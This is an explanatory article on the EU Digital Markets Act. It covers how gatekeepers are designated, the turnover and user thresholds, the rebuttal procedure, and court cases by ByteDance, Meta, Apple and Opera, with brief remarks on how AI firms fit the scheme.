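# The EU Digital Markets Act: how gatekeepers are designated, what they must then do, and whether the scheme suits AI power concentration

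## What the Digital Markets Act is and how its steps follow one another

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, governs how the largest digital platforms treat the businesses and people who depend on them. It applies only to "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper is a company that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated because it runs at least one service, such as a search engine or an app store, that many businesses need to reach their customers. Those businesses are the platform's business users, and anyone else who uses the service is an end user. Once designated, a gatekeeper must follow a set list of duties, such as letting people uninstall its apps and not ranking its own products more favourably than a competitor's. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper for breaking these rules and, after repeated breaches, order changes to the company's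 structure.

### Why the EU added rules that apply in advance

Before the Digital Markets Act, competition law already gave the Commission some power over large platforms. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, and Article 101 prohibits agreements that restrict competition. To use Article 102, officials must define a market, establish that the company dominates it, and show that a particular practice was capable of harming competition there. The company can reply that the practice was objectively justified or made the service more efficient. All of this happens after the conduct has begun, and often long after it.

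The usual example is Google Shopping. In November 2010 the Commission opened formal proceedings over complaints that Google displayed its own price-comparison service prominently in search results and pushed rival services down the page. The Commission spent several years negotiating commitments with Google but did not accept them. In June 2017 it ordered Google to stop and fined it €2.42 billion. Google challenged the decision in court and lost, then lost its appeal in September 2024, almost fourteen years after the case began and too late to do much for comparison sites that had lost their traffic in 2010.

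Besides delay, the legislators objected in the recitals (the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the articles) that competition law reaches only certain kinds of market power. A platform can control access to millions of customers without being dominant in any market as competition lawyers define one. National governments had also started to pass their own platform laws, and companies faced the prospect of different rules in different member states.

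The Act removes most of what made the Google Shopping case slow. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not favour its own services in ranking, and the Commission can enforce that rule without first defining a market or proving harm. According to its recitals, the Act aims to keep markets open and fair whatever the "actual, potential or presumed effects" of a given gatekeeper's conduct. Articles 101 and 102 of the EU's founding treaty still apply, so the Commission can also bring an ordinary abuse-of-dominance case against the same company.

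The drawback of this shortcut is that a gatekeeper cannot escape a duty by proving that its users benefit from the forbidden practice, even though some of them may. The European Commission concedes in the questions and answers on the law in its *DMA Review* that people may notice less seamless integration between services and may have to make choices that the platform used to make for them. It regards these as small frictions that will fade, but people who liked the integration might disagree.

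### Contestability and fairness

One of the Act's two declared goals is contestability, by which the European Union means the ability of other companies to overcome barriers to entry and expansion and to challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of what they offer. A market can lack contestability even when it has more than one gatekeeper. Apple and Google both supply phone operating systems, for example, yet a newcomer would struggle to launch a third. The legislators therefore wanted competition within platforms as well as between them, which is why Apple must allow other companies' app stores on the iPhone.

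Unfairness is an imbalance between the rights and obligations of business users from which the gatekeeper gains a disproportionate advantage. A clear example is an app store's ban on developers telling their customers about a cheaper offer elsewhere. The ban also reduces contestability because it protects the store from rival sales channels. The goals of fairness and contestability overlap in this way, as set out in the recitals.

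Both definitions concern dealings between businesses. Neither mentions the political influence that a very large company may gain, and the duties were not written to address it.

### From proposal to binding duties

The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, together with the Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and platform responsibility. According to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had both encouraged the Commission earlier that year to look into such rules. The chronology at europeansources.info dates the informal deal between Parliament and the Council to 24 March 2022, only fifteen months after the proposal.

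The Act entered into force on 1 November 2022 and began to apply on 2 May 2023. The Commission adopted its first designations on 5 September 2023 and announced them the next day. The designated companies had six months to prepare, so the duties first applied to them in March 2024. The Commission must review the law every three years. In its first review, in April 2026, it concluded that the Act needed no revision, but acknowledged that it had only about two years of evidence.

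### Ten kinds of service, listed one at a time

The Act covers ten kinds of digital service, which it calls core platform services. The table lists them alongside the services the Commission had designated as of May 2026.

| Core platform service | What it includes | Designated services |
|---|---|---|
| Online intermediation services | Marketplaces, app stores, booking sites | Google Play, Google Maps and Google Shopping (Alphabet); Marketplace (Amazon); App Store (Apple); Booking.com (Booking) |
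| Online search engines | General web search | Google Search (Alphabet) |
| Online social networking services | Platforms for connecting and sharing | Facebook and Instagram (Meta); LinkedIn (Microsoft); TikTok (ByteDance) |
| Video-sharing platform services | Sites for videos that users upload | YouTube (Alphabet) |
| Number-independent interpersonal communications services | Messaging and calling apps that run outside the telephone numbering system | WhatsApp and Messenger (Meta) |
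| Operating systems | Software that controls a device and runs its apps | Android (Alphabet); iOS and iPadOS (Apple); Windows (Microsoft) |
| Web browsers | Software for viewing web pages | Chrome (Alphabet); Safari (Apple) |
| Virtual assistants | Software that handles requests and, through them, opens other services or controls devices | None |
| Cloud computing services | Computing power and storage rented over the internet | None |
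| Online advertising services | Advertising networks and exchanges, if the company also provides one of the other nine services | The advertising services of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta |

That makes seven gatekeepers and 23 services. The European Commission designated six of the companies in September 2023. Its *Gatekeepers Portal* lists the later changes: Apple's iPadOS joined the list on 29 April 2024, Booking became the seventh gatekeeper on 13 May 2024, and Facebook Marketplace was removed on 23 April 2025. The two empty rows, virtual assistants and cloud computing, are the closest to AI.

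The Commission designates gatekeepers service by service. It looks at the turnover or market value of the whole corporate group but counts users separately for each service, and its decision must list the services that are important gateways in their own right. Microsoft, for example, is a gatekeeper for Windows and LinkedIn but not for its Edge browser, a decision that the Norwegian browser company Opera has challenged in court. In early December 2026, Microsoft was not a gatekeeper for its cloud service Azure either. According to EUbusiness' *Microsoft, Amazon Cloud face new scrutiny under EU internet rules* (2026), however, the Commission had taken the view in June that Azure and Amazon's cloud service should both join the list.

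Services can also be taken off the list one at a time. Meta removed business sellers from Facebook Marketplace and asked the Commission to reconsider its listing. According to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), officials found that too few business users remained and took Marketplace off the list, while Meta stayed a gatekeeper for its other listed services.

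A few duties extend beyond the listed services. A gatekeeper needs the user's consent to combine personal data from a listed service with data from any of its other services. It must also tell the Commission about every planned acquisition in the digital sector, even one too small for ordinary merger control.

### The sequence from thresholds to structural remedies

A company that crosses fixed thresholds for size and users, among them 45 million monthly end users in the EU, must notify the Commission within two months. With its notification it may submit a rebuttal, arguing that it is not a gatekeeper for that service despite meeting the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate the company, unless the rebuttal manifestly calls into question the presumption that it is a gatekeeper. In that case the Commission may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish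 in five months. Within six months of the decision that lists a service, the company must comply with the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7 for that service and report how it does so. If it is unclear what a duty requires in practice, the Commission can adopt a specification decision setting out the measures that gatekeeper must take. If the Commission suspects a breach, it opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings, and tries to reach a non-compliance decision within twelve months. In that decision it orders the company to stop and may fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or 20% if it repeats a similar breach on the same service within eight years. Three non-compliance decisions within eight years amount to systematic non-compliance. If the company has also maintained or strengthened its position, the Commission may, after a further market investigation, impose a structural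 remedy such as the sale of a business.

The Commission can also designate a company that misses some of the thresholds if a market investigation finds that it still holds a gatekeeper's position. A gatekeeper can later lose that status, since the Commission must re-examine it at least every three years and can do so sooner if the facts change.

The first group of companies went through the early steps on schedule. The Act began to apply in May 2023, companies had to notify the Commission by early July, the Commission designated the gatekeepers in September, and their duties began in March 2024. This took ten months, whereas the Google Shopping case took more than six and a half years from its opening to an order to stop the conduct. The comparison somewhat overstates the Act's speed, because those ten months only brought the companies under the rules and did not include establishing a breach.

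The later steps have gone more slowly. The European Commission reported that it had opened seven non-compliance proceedings by April 2026. Two of them, against Apple and Meta, ended in fines after thirteen months, close to the twelve-month target. A third closed without a finding of breach after Apple changed its practices. The other four were still open, including one opened in March 2024 on whether Google favours its own services in search results, the same question as in the older Google Shopping case. Officials no longer have to prove harm to competition, but they still have to decide what counts as equal treatment in search results, and Google has a strong incentive to contest their decision.

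### Who enforces the Act

Only the Commission can designate a gatekeeper or fine one under the Act. In a 2021 note on the draft, the Council of the European Union described the Commission as the "sole final enforcer". Two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, Henna Virkkunen and Teresa Ribera, share the responsibility. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU courts, where Apple, Meta and ByteDance have all contested designations.

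National competition authorities can help the Commission with market investigations and inspections. They also take complaints from rivals and users, and must pass these to the Commission if they see a possible breach. They may not take decisions that contradict the Commission's. Member states may not impose further duties on gatekeepers to promote contestability or fairness, but they can still apply their own competition law to them.

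Formal decisions are a small part of enforcement. The Commission says its primary method is constant "regulatory dialogue", in which officials discuss a gatekeeper's plans with the company and the businesses affected, and press for changes before opening a case. The Act supports this approach by requiring gatekeepers to demonstrate that they comply.

### In what sense the scheme is tiered

A company's duties under the Act depend mainly on whether it is designated as a gatekeeper. A company that is not designated owes none of the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7, while one that is owes practically all of them. Booking, with one listed service, is subject to the same rules as Alphabet, with eight. Where duties differ, they mostly depend on the type of service. Only a search engine has search data to share with rivals, and only a messaging app has to open itself to other messaging apps. The exception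 is an emerging gatekeeper, a company that does not yet hold an entrenched position but foreseeably soon will. The Commission may apply to it just the few duties needed to stop it from entrenching itself by unfair means.

The remaining steps are increasingly severe enforcement measures, which a company faces for breaking the rules. A gatekeeper that doubled in size while following the rules would face no heavier duties on its listed services. To impose the most severe remedies, the Commission must show that the company has at least maintained its position, but growth alone never triggers them.

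The duties are "in advance" only in the sense that they apply before anyone has proved an abuse. They usually take effect well after the company has become powerful, because the presumption of an entrenched position requires a service to have met the user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

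## The numerical thresholds that create a presumption

The three-year requirement is part of the test in Article 3. Under Article 3(1), a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three criteria: it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, it provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users, and it holds an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably hold one soon. Words like "significant" and "entrenched" are open to dispute, so Article 3(2) sets quantitative thresholds for each criterion. If a company reaches all of them, the Commission presumes it is a gatekeeper, and the company has to prove otherwise.

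### The figures

| Criterion | Quantitative threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion; in either case, the same core platform service in at least three member states | Turnover: each of the last three financial years. Market value: average over the last financial year |
| Important gateway | In the EU, 45 million or more end users a month and 10,000 or more business users a year | Last financial year |
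| Entrenched and durable position | The same two user figures | Each of the last three financial years |

A company meets the financial test if either its EU turnover is at least €7.5 billion in each of three years or its market capitalisation averages at least €75 billion over one year. Market capitalisation is the combined price of all a company's shares, or an equivalent estimate if the company has no listed shares. This value reflects the company's business worldwide, so a company with modest European sales can pass if investors value it highly enough. People often misquote the €75 billion as a turnover figure, which makes the turnover threshold look ten times higher than it is.

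The financial figures apply to the whole corporate group, so even a minor service passes that part of the test if its owner is large enough. Once a company is a gatekeeper, the financial figures no longer apply. It must notify the Commission of any further service that has met the user figures for three years and, after an acquisition, of any service that newly reaches them.

### How the Annex counts users

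An annex to the Act explains how to count users. The Council of the European Union added it during the negotiations in 2021 to make the law clearer and designation faster. The annex has the same legal force as the articles, according to the General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026), Meta's challenge to two of its designations.

The Annex requires companies to count unique users, with each person counted once a month and each business once a year, however often they use the service. Companies start from signed-in accounts, which carry the lowest risk of counting someone twice. If people can also use the service without signing in, the company must supply a second measure that includes them, based on cookies or internet addresses, for example. Companies then average the monthly figures over most of the financial year. They may leave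 out a month with an unforeseen peak or drop, but not one with a peak that comes every year, such as during an annual sale.

Very little activity is enough to make someone an active user. One query a month counts for a search engine, and one advertisement seen counts for an advertising service. The definition of a business user varies more:

| Service | Who counts as an active business user in a given year |
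|---|---|
| Marketplace, app store or booking site | A business that listed an item or concluded a transaction |
| Search engine | A business whose website is in the search index |
| Web browser | A business whose website someone opened in the browser, or that offered an extension for it |
| Operating system | A developer that offered, published or updated software for it |
| Messaging service | A business that communicated directly with an end user |

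A search engine or browser with 45 million users will almost inevitably have 10,000 business users under these definitions, because businesses count even if they have no dealings with it. The business-user threshold matters much more for a marketplace, where its operator can decide who may sell.

Companies count their own users. The European Union asks them for their best approximation and an explanation of their method, and the Commission can demand a different measure if it doubts the result. The Annex gives companies no legal basis for tracking people to count them. The disputes that have reached court have been less about measurement than about where one service ends and another begins.

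Meta argued that Messenger was only Facebook's chat function and should not count as a separate service. At least 80% of Messenger's monthly users in 2022 also used other parts of Facebook. The General Court of the European Union rejected the argument in June 2026. Most people on phones opened Messenger through its own app, they could use it with a deactivated Facebook account, and Meta offered businesses tools made specifically for it. The Annex also requires companies to count integrated services separately if they belong to different categories, and Messenger is a messaging service while Facebook is a social network.

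According to the European Union court's press summary, the Commission did not have to exclude Messenger users who also use Facebook, because the same person can be an active user of several services. Otherwise, Meta could have excluded most of Messenger's users from the count simply because they also used Facebook.

Apple, by contrast, wants its App Store counted as a separate service on each type of device. The Commission treated it as one service across all Apple devices, and Apple challenged that in court. The case was still pending when the Commission reported on it in May 2026. Counting the stores separately would give each of them fewer users, and some might fall below 45 million. Although Meta wanted fewer services and Apple wanted more, both companies' preferred boundaries would have reduced what the Act covers.

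### Deadlines, and an invented company

A company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting all the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days, a little over two calendar months, to designate it. That period starts only when the Commission has complete information, so an incomplete notification delays the decision. A company gains little by staying silent, though, because if it fails to notify and then fails to answer a request for information, the Commission can designate it using whatever information it has. The Commission must also check at least once a year whether any new companies qualify.

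Suppose that Larkfield, an invented marketplace for furniture, operates in twelve member states and that its financial year is the calendar year.

| Year | EU turnover | Average market value | Monthly end users | Yearly business users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | €5.2 billion | €50 billion | 41 million | 14,000 |
| 2028 | €6.4 billion | €62 billion | 47 million | 19,000 |
| 2029 | €7.6 billion | €71 billion | 53 million | 26,000 |
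| 2030 | €8.3 billion | €83 billion | 58 million | 31,000 |

In 2027 Larkfield has enough business users but too few end users. In 2028 it meets both user thresholds, so it is presumed to be an important gateway, but it does not meet the financial threshold and has had enough users for only one year. In 2029 its turnover passes €7.5 billion for the first time. This has no effect yet, because turnover must stay at that level for three years and Larkfield's market value is still below €75 billion.

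At the end of 2030 Larkfield meets the whole test. Its average market value for the year is above €75 billion, so its short turnover record no longer matters. It has also met the user figures in 2028, 2029 and 2030. It must notify the Commission by the end of February 2031. If the notification is complete and Larkfield does not contest the presumption, the Commission has until about the second week of May to designate it. Larkfield must comply with the duties six months later, in November 2031. That is nearly three years after the end of 2028, the first year in which it had 45 million users.

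Small changes in the figures could delay that date by a year or more. If Larkfield's market value had averaged €74 billion in each of 2030 and 2031, it would have qualified through turnover instead, but only after 2031, its third year above €7.5 billion. If its end users had dipped to 44 million in 2029, the three-year record would have restarted in 2030, and Larkfield could not have met the test before the end of 2032, a delay of two years.

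### Booking.com

Booking, which runs the hotel reservation site Booking.com, went through this procedure in 2024. On 1 March, two months after its 2023 financial year ended, it notified the Commission that by its own assessment it met the thresholds. The Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 13 May, according to its announcement, *Commission designates Booking as a gatekeeper* (2024). That was the last day allowed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced notifications from Booking as potential gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act*. Booking then had until mid-November to comply with most of the duties, but it had to start telling the Commission about planned acquisitions immediately.

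The three-year requirement probably helps to explain why Booking.com, though long established, was not in the first group of gatekeepers. For the September 2023 designations, the Commission looked at user figures from 2020 to 2022, and the pandemic had halted much of the travel industry in 2020. By March 2024, the relevant years were 2021 to 2023. This explanation is an inference, because the Commission's announcement gave no user figures for any of those years. If it is right, one bad year kept Booking.com outside the rules for several months after its competitors for advertising and search traffic had come under them.

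The Commission treated Booking's car-hire site, RentalCars.com, as part of the same service as Booking.com, although it had its own website and app. Meta argued in court that this was inconsistent with the Commission's decision to treat Messenger as separate from Facebook. The judges distinguished the two cases because Booking's customers could hire a car without opening a separate app, while most Messenger users used its dedicated app.

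On the same day, the Commission decided not to designate the advertising services of TikTok and X. Both met the thresholds, but their owners had persuaded the Commission that neither service was an important gateway.

### Splitting a service, or shrinking it

Fixed thresholds give companies a reason to stay just below them. Article 13(1) therefore prohibits a company from dividing a service, by contractual, technical or any other means, in order to avoid them. The Commission can still designate a company that does so. Larkfield could not avoid the thresholds by running one site for northern Europe and another for the south, each with 29 million users. The Annex rules out treating services of the same kind as distinct mainly because they have different web addresses or serve different regions. If the Commission suspects such a split, it can require the company to provide any information it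 needs to check.

A company may, however, genuinely reduce the number of people or businesses that use its service. Meta did this with Facebook Marketplace, the first service to leave the list.

Marketplace's business users were difficult to count because businesses could sell through ordinary personal profiles. The Commission borrowed a method Meta had used internally and counted "power sellers", meaning users who posted at least 28 listings in a month, at least 80% of them in the same category. Marketplace had more than 100,000 such users in each year from 2020 to 2022, over ten times the threshold.

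On 31 July 2023, Meta limited Marketplace users to 20 listings a month in most categories and five for vehicles, car parts or property. This made it impossible to be a power seller, which required at least 23 listings in one category (80% of 28 is 22.4). The Commission nevertheless designated Marketplace in September. It reasoned that it had to rely on the three previous financial years and that someone with 20 furniture listings a month might still be a business.

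Meta went further that winter and removed more than 150,000 EU sellers from Marketplace, as Hirst (2025) reports in *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke*. On 5 March 2024, two days before its duties took effect, Meta asked the European Commission under Article 4 to end Marketplace's designation. The Commission agreed on 23 April 2025, after finding that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. Meta had to comply in the meantime, including by letting people use Marketplace without Facebook, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

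The presumption had required three years of high figures, but one year of low figures was enough for removal. This makes some sense, because a service with few business users is not much of a gateway, whatever its history. But it also means a company can leave the list faster than a growing one can join it.

Meta continued its court case, and in June 2026 the General Court of the European Union annulled the original designation of Marketplace. The court held that the three-year period applies to the user figures but not to the earlier question of what kind of service Marketplace was. The Commission had to answer that question from the facts on the day of its decision. Marketplace could be designated only if businesses could use it to offer goods to consumers, and the Commission had not properly analysed whether they still could after the July limits. The judges called part of the Commission's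 reasoning "vague and hypothetical".

This was the first successful challenge to a gatekeeper designation, according to Harneys' *EU Court partially annuls Meta's "gatekeeper" designations under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Agence Europe's *European Commission expects "limited" impact following cancellation of Meta's designation* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson called the impact "limited" because Marketplace had already left the list. But that removal took effect only from April 2025, whereas the annulment cancels the designation from the beginning and could support a claim for damages by Meta. The judgment leaves the Commission free to designate Marketplace again if its user numbers recover, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta* (2026).

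The episode is awkward for a law meant to protect business users, because the sellers lost access to Marketplace instead of getting fairer treatment on it. In the Commission's defence, no business can now depend on Marketplace in the way that worried the legislators. Few other gatekeepers could copy Meta, because Marketplace could survive on private sales, but Booking.com without hotels or the App Store without developers would have little to offer.

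### Who can change the figures

The €7.5 billion and €75 billion thresholds and the two user thresholds are written into Article 3(2), so changing them takes new legislation by the European Parliament and the Council. The Commission can change only the counting method, through a delegated act, which supplements or amends limited parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. Parliament or the Council can block such an act within two months, and either can revoke the Commission's power altogether. That power runs for five years from November 2022 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

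This leaves the Commission some influence over who crosses the thresholds. For example, it could raise a cloud provider's count by redefining an active business user, without changing the threshold of 10,000. The financial thresholds are not indexed to inflation, so they become slightly easier to reach each year. The Commission left them unchanged in its first review.

### Why these figures, and what they miss

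The recitals of the Digital Markets Act list the features that worried legislators because they make platforms hard to challenge: extreme economies of scale, strong network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join), users who are locked in, and advantages from data. These are hard to measure, and a company and a regulator could disagree about each of them indefinitely. Turnover and user numbers are much cruder measures, but a company already knows its turnover and can estimate its users, so it can work out whether it has to notify the regulator.

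The general size of each figure has a rationale. Forty-five million is about a tenth of the EU's population. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to become, so it can identify one that is powerful but does not yet earn much. But the exact financial thresholds were negotiated. The Commission proposed €6.5 billion in turnover or €65 billion in market value, Parliament wanted €8 billion and €80 billion so that the law would apply to fewer companies, and the final figures were €7.5 billion and €75 billion. Nobody has shown that a platform becomes harder to challenge at €7.5 billion than at €6.5 billion.

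The Digital Services Act also uses 45 million monthly users to decide which platforms face its strictest rules. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) describes that threshold as a size test, not a finding of wrongdoing. Unlike the DMA's presumption, it doesn't require a minimum turnover, a minimum number of business users or a three-year record, so a fast-growing service can meet it much sooner. ChatGPT has already met it, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

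Some services meet the Digital Markets Act's numerical thresholds without being important gateways, as the Commission concluded about Apple Maps and Apple's advertising service in February 2026. The thresholds also leave out several kinds of power.

The Act's presumption may not cover a company whose power lies within a single country. Germany, France, Italy and Spain are the only member states with more than 45 million inhabitants, so a marketplace used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would still fall short of the user threshold. National competition authorities can still act against such a company.

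The figures are also a poor measure of dependence. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as much as someone who uses it for hours every day, and a business with one forgotten listing counts as much as one that makes all its sales there. A company whose power comes from a few very large customers may not meet the thresholds. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services do not, although thousands of other digital services run on them. An AI developer could be worth far more than €75 billion and supply governments, banks and hospitals without running any service listed in the Act that 10,000 businesses use to reach their customers.

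Requiring a three-year record excludes services that are only briefly popular and spares companies from rebuilding their products after one exceptional year. But the delay can harm other companies. If a service gained 100 million European users within months of its launch, its competitors might be gone before the presumption applied, and the businesses that relied on it might have no alternative.

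## How companies rebut the presumption

A company that meets all the thresholds can still present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" under Article 3(5) that a service, exceptionally, fails one of the three criteria in Article 3(1) because of the circumstances in which it operates. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission may reject them at once and designate the company. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. The duties do not apply to the service during the investigation.

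### What a company has to show

The company carries the burden of proof, and recital 23 of the Act limits what it can argue. The Commission should consider only points that relate directly to the thresholds, such as how far a service exceeds them or how large it is compared with other services of its kind. It has to disregard arguments about how to define the market or about how the company's conduct makes the service more efficient.

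The Act does not define "manifestly". ByteDance, which owns TikTok, argued in court that it needed only to raise doubts about the presumption. The General Court (2024), where Commission decisions are first challenged, disagreed. It held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question, although it does not have to disprove it conclusively.

The court was more generous about the form of the evidence, which does not have to be numerical. It also treated the list of relevant points in recital 23 as examples. For an entrenched position, the recital mentions only the number of years a service has met the thresholds. The judges reasoned that if companies could argue about nothing else, they could never rebut that part of the presumption.

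A company must give the Commission its arguments with the notification and link each one to a particular criterion. ByteDance had sent the Commission data on competing services to show that TikTok was not an important gateway. When it later used some of the same data in court to show that TikTok's position was not entrenched, the judges refused to consider them because ByteDance had not made that argument to the Commission.

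### Which services escaped designation

| Commission's response | Services | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without an investigation | Gmail (Alphabet), Outlook.com (Microsoft), Samsung's browser | September 2023 |
| Accepted without an investigation | The advertising services of TikTok and X | May 2024 |
| Accepted without an investigation | Apple Maps and Apple's advertising service | February 2026 |
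| Accepted after an investigation | iMessage (Apple); Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising (Microsoft) | February 2024 |
| Accepted after an investigation | X's social network | October 2024 |
| Rejected | TikTok (ByteDance); Messenger and Marketplace (Meta) | September 2023 |

The Commission accepted the rebuttals for twelve of these fifteen services. That success rate probably makes rebuttal look easier than it is, because companies tend to contest designation where they have a good case. Alphabet, for example, would have struggled to argue that Google Search was unimportant. All five services that the Commission investigated avoided designation, each after a little over five months, so persuading the Commission to open an investigation has been the decisive step.

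The most successful argument was that a service was small compared with its rivals, even if tens of millions of people used it. Microsoft produced data showing that Bing accounted for 3.6% of search engine activity and that Google Search was 25 times larger. Edge accounted for 5.8% of browser activity, and Chrome was ten times larger. Apple Maps and Apple's advertising service avoided designation for similar reasons.

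Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the decision on Edge. If Edge had been listed, Microsoft would have had to show people opening it for the first time a choice of alternatives, probably including Opera. The General Court dismissed the challenge in September 2026. According to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026), Opera argued that the Commission had in effect relied on market shares, although recital 23 rules out arguments about market definition. The judges replied that the Commission had compared browsers with browsers without defining any market. The distinction is subtle but workable because the Act itself supplies the categories.

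Microsoft's limited control over its own browser also helped its case. Edge runs on Blink, the engine that turns a website's code into a page on the screen, and the Chromium project's administrators must approve any changes to Blink. Microsoft could modify its own copy, but it had adopted Blink because websites worked badly with its previous engine. According to the EU court's press release, the Commission could take this dependence into account.

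Opera's best evidence was about Windows. Microsoft pre-installs Edge, opens links in it by default and has shown people a message discouraging them from downloading another browser. The court accepted these facts but found that they had not made Edge important enough. On Windows computers, people spent 20% to 30% of their browsing time in Edge and 50% to 60% in Chrome, which they had to download.

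Weak demand from businesses also helped companies rebut the presumption. When the Commission surveyed businesses and other interested companies about Edge, fewer than a third called it important or crucial. After investigating X, the Commission likewise concluded that its social network was not an important gateway for businesses, even though it met both user thresholds.

Size matters less for email because a business can write to Gmail users from any email provider, whereas it needs a TikTok account to reach people on TikTok. This difference probably helps explain why Gmail was not designated despite its huge user base. It also counted against ByteDance, which had argued that businesses did not depend on TikTok because they could find the same people elsewhere. The General Court held that a service need not be the only route to customers, as long as it is an important one and businesses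 have to join the service to use it.

### ByteDance's arguments about TikTok

ByteDance sued in November 2023 and asked the court to suspend its designation in the meantime. The court refused the suspension in February 2024, so the duties applied from March. It dismissed the case in July.

On the first criterion, ByteDance argued that it had no significant impact on the EU's internal market. Its EU turnover had never reached €7.5 billion, and it met the financial test only through its market value, most of which came from its business in China. The Commission had called the low turnover irrelevant. The judges found that this was a legal error, but it did not help ByteDance because low turnover could not rebut the presumption by itself. Otherwise a company would have to meet both financial thresholds instead of either one. It also did not matter where the market value came from, since ByteDance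 could use wealth created in China to strengthen its position in Europe. TikTok already had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, so it had plenty of potential to earn more there.

ByteDance gave four reasons for denying that TikTok was an important gateway. The first was that it lacked an ecosystem, a group of connected services that reinforce one another, such as Meta and Alphabet have. The judges answered that a single service can be a gateway, and that TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram without an ecosystem like Meta's.

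ByteDance's second reason was that people use several social networks at once, known as multi-homing. About 82% of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77% on Facebook. But its own data showed that, for every network it listed, more than 65% of users also used two others. If multi-homing were enough to rebut the presumption, hardly any social network could be a gateway, although the Act expressly covers social networks. The court thought time spent on each service was more informative, and young people in particular spent more time on TikTok than on its rivals.

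ByteDance also compared TikTok's size with that of its competitors, as Microsoft had done for Bing and Edge. The argument was much weaker for TikTok, which was half the size of Facebook, than for Bing, which was one twenty-fifth the size of Google Search. In court, ByteDance claimed for the first time that TikTok had only 5% to 10% of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges rejected this figure because it came too late and because the nine platforms included YouTube, which belongs to a different category under the Act.

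Finally, ByteDance pointed to its modest advertising income. The Commission had dismissed this as irrelevant to a social network. The court held that this was another error, because businesses use advertisements to reach customers there. But ByteDance's figures left out businesses that reach people by posting videos or paying influencers. Its data on how actively businesses used TikTok covered only those that had formally registered, which TikTok had made possible only in 2022 and only in some countries.

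The best-known argument concerned the third criterion. ByteDance argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta and Alphabet and so could not be a gatekeeper. Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts, which ByteDance said were growing faster than TikTok. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but found that it had since become a gatekeeper. Competition from Meta and Alphabet did little to help ByteDance's case, because both are gatekeepers and the Act is meant above all to let other companies compete.

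This part of the ruling is open to question. TikTok gained 125 million EU users in about four years against two much larger companies, which suggests that a newcomer could challenge a leading social network. The judges treated the same growth as a sign that TikTok was entrenched, but rapid growth shows that people want a service and is weak evidence that they would find it hard to leave. The court's reasoning on network effects was stronger, because ByteDance had produced almost no evidence that TikTok lacked them.

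ByteDance also complained that the Commission had found it had an ecosystem without first giving it a chance to respond, and the court agreed that this infringed its right to be heard. The Commission had also made errors on turnover and advertising, but none of the three errors affected the result because its other reasons were sufficient. ByteDance's remaining claim, of unequal treatment, also failed, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA’s Little Piece of Heaven*.

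### Apple's and Meta's cases

In July 2026 the General Court rejected Apple's argument that its App Store should be counted separately on each type of device. Apple said that only the iPhone store would then have been above the thresholds. According to *Digital services* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, Apple's five stores all serve the same purpose, connecting developers with users, and differ mainly because of the devices they run on.

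Apple lost its challenge to the designation of iOS. Its main argument was that the Act's interoperability rule, which requires it to let other companies' products work with its operating system, was unlawful. The judges would not consider this argument because the Commission had not used the rule to designate Apple. Apple would have to raise it against a decision that applies the rule.

Apple had already won its rebuttal for iMessage, but it still challenged the Commission's classification of iMessage as the kind of messaging service the Act covers. The court declared this part of the case inadmissible because the classification has no legal effect on Apple unless the Commission also lists iMessage as an important gateway.

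In the Meta judgment of June 2026, the court held that the Commission could reject Meta's rebuttal on Messenger without an investigation because Meta had not sufficiently substantiated its arguments, according to the European Union court's press release. Meta's success in overturning Marketplace's designation depended on whether the service still belonged to a category covered by the Act, not on rebutting the presumption, because the thresholds create no presumption about which category a service belongs to.

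A company with a large service may thus do better to dispute what the service is than how important it is. The law firm Harneys regards the judgment as a precedent for companies that can show substantive changes to how a product works. Both routes have limits, as Apple found with its app stores.

Each side had two months and ten days to appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. There were no public reports of an appeal in Apple's or Meta's case by early December 2026, although official notices can take weeks to appear.

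### Whether the burden is too heavy

ByteDance appealed, and its case was the first about a gatekeeper designation to reach the Court of Justice. The court's Grand Chamber heard it on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe’s top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). Crofts (2026) reports in *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status* that ByteDance's lawyers argued the company only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it outright. They also said that a law written for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers. Courthouse News reports that the Commission replied that TikTok's explosive growth was the reason to apply the law, which was meant to act before a platform became untouchable.

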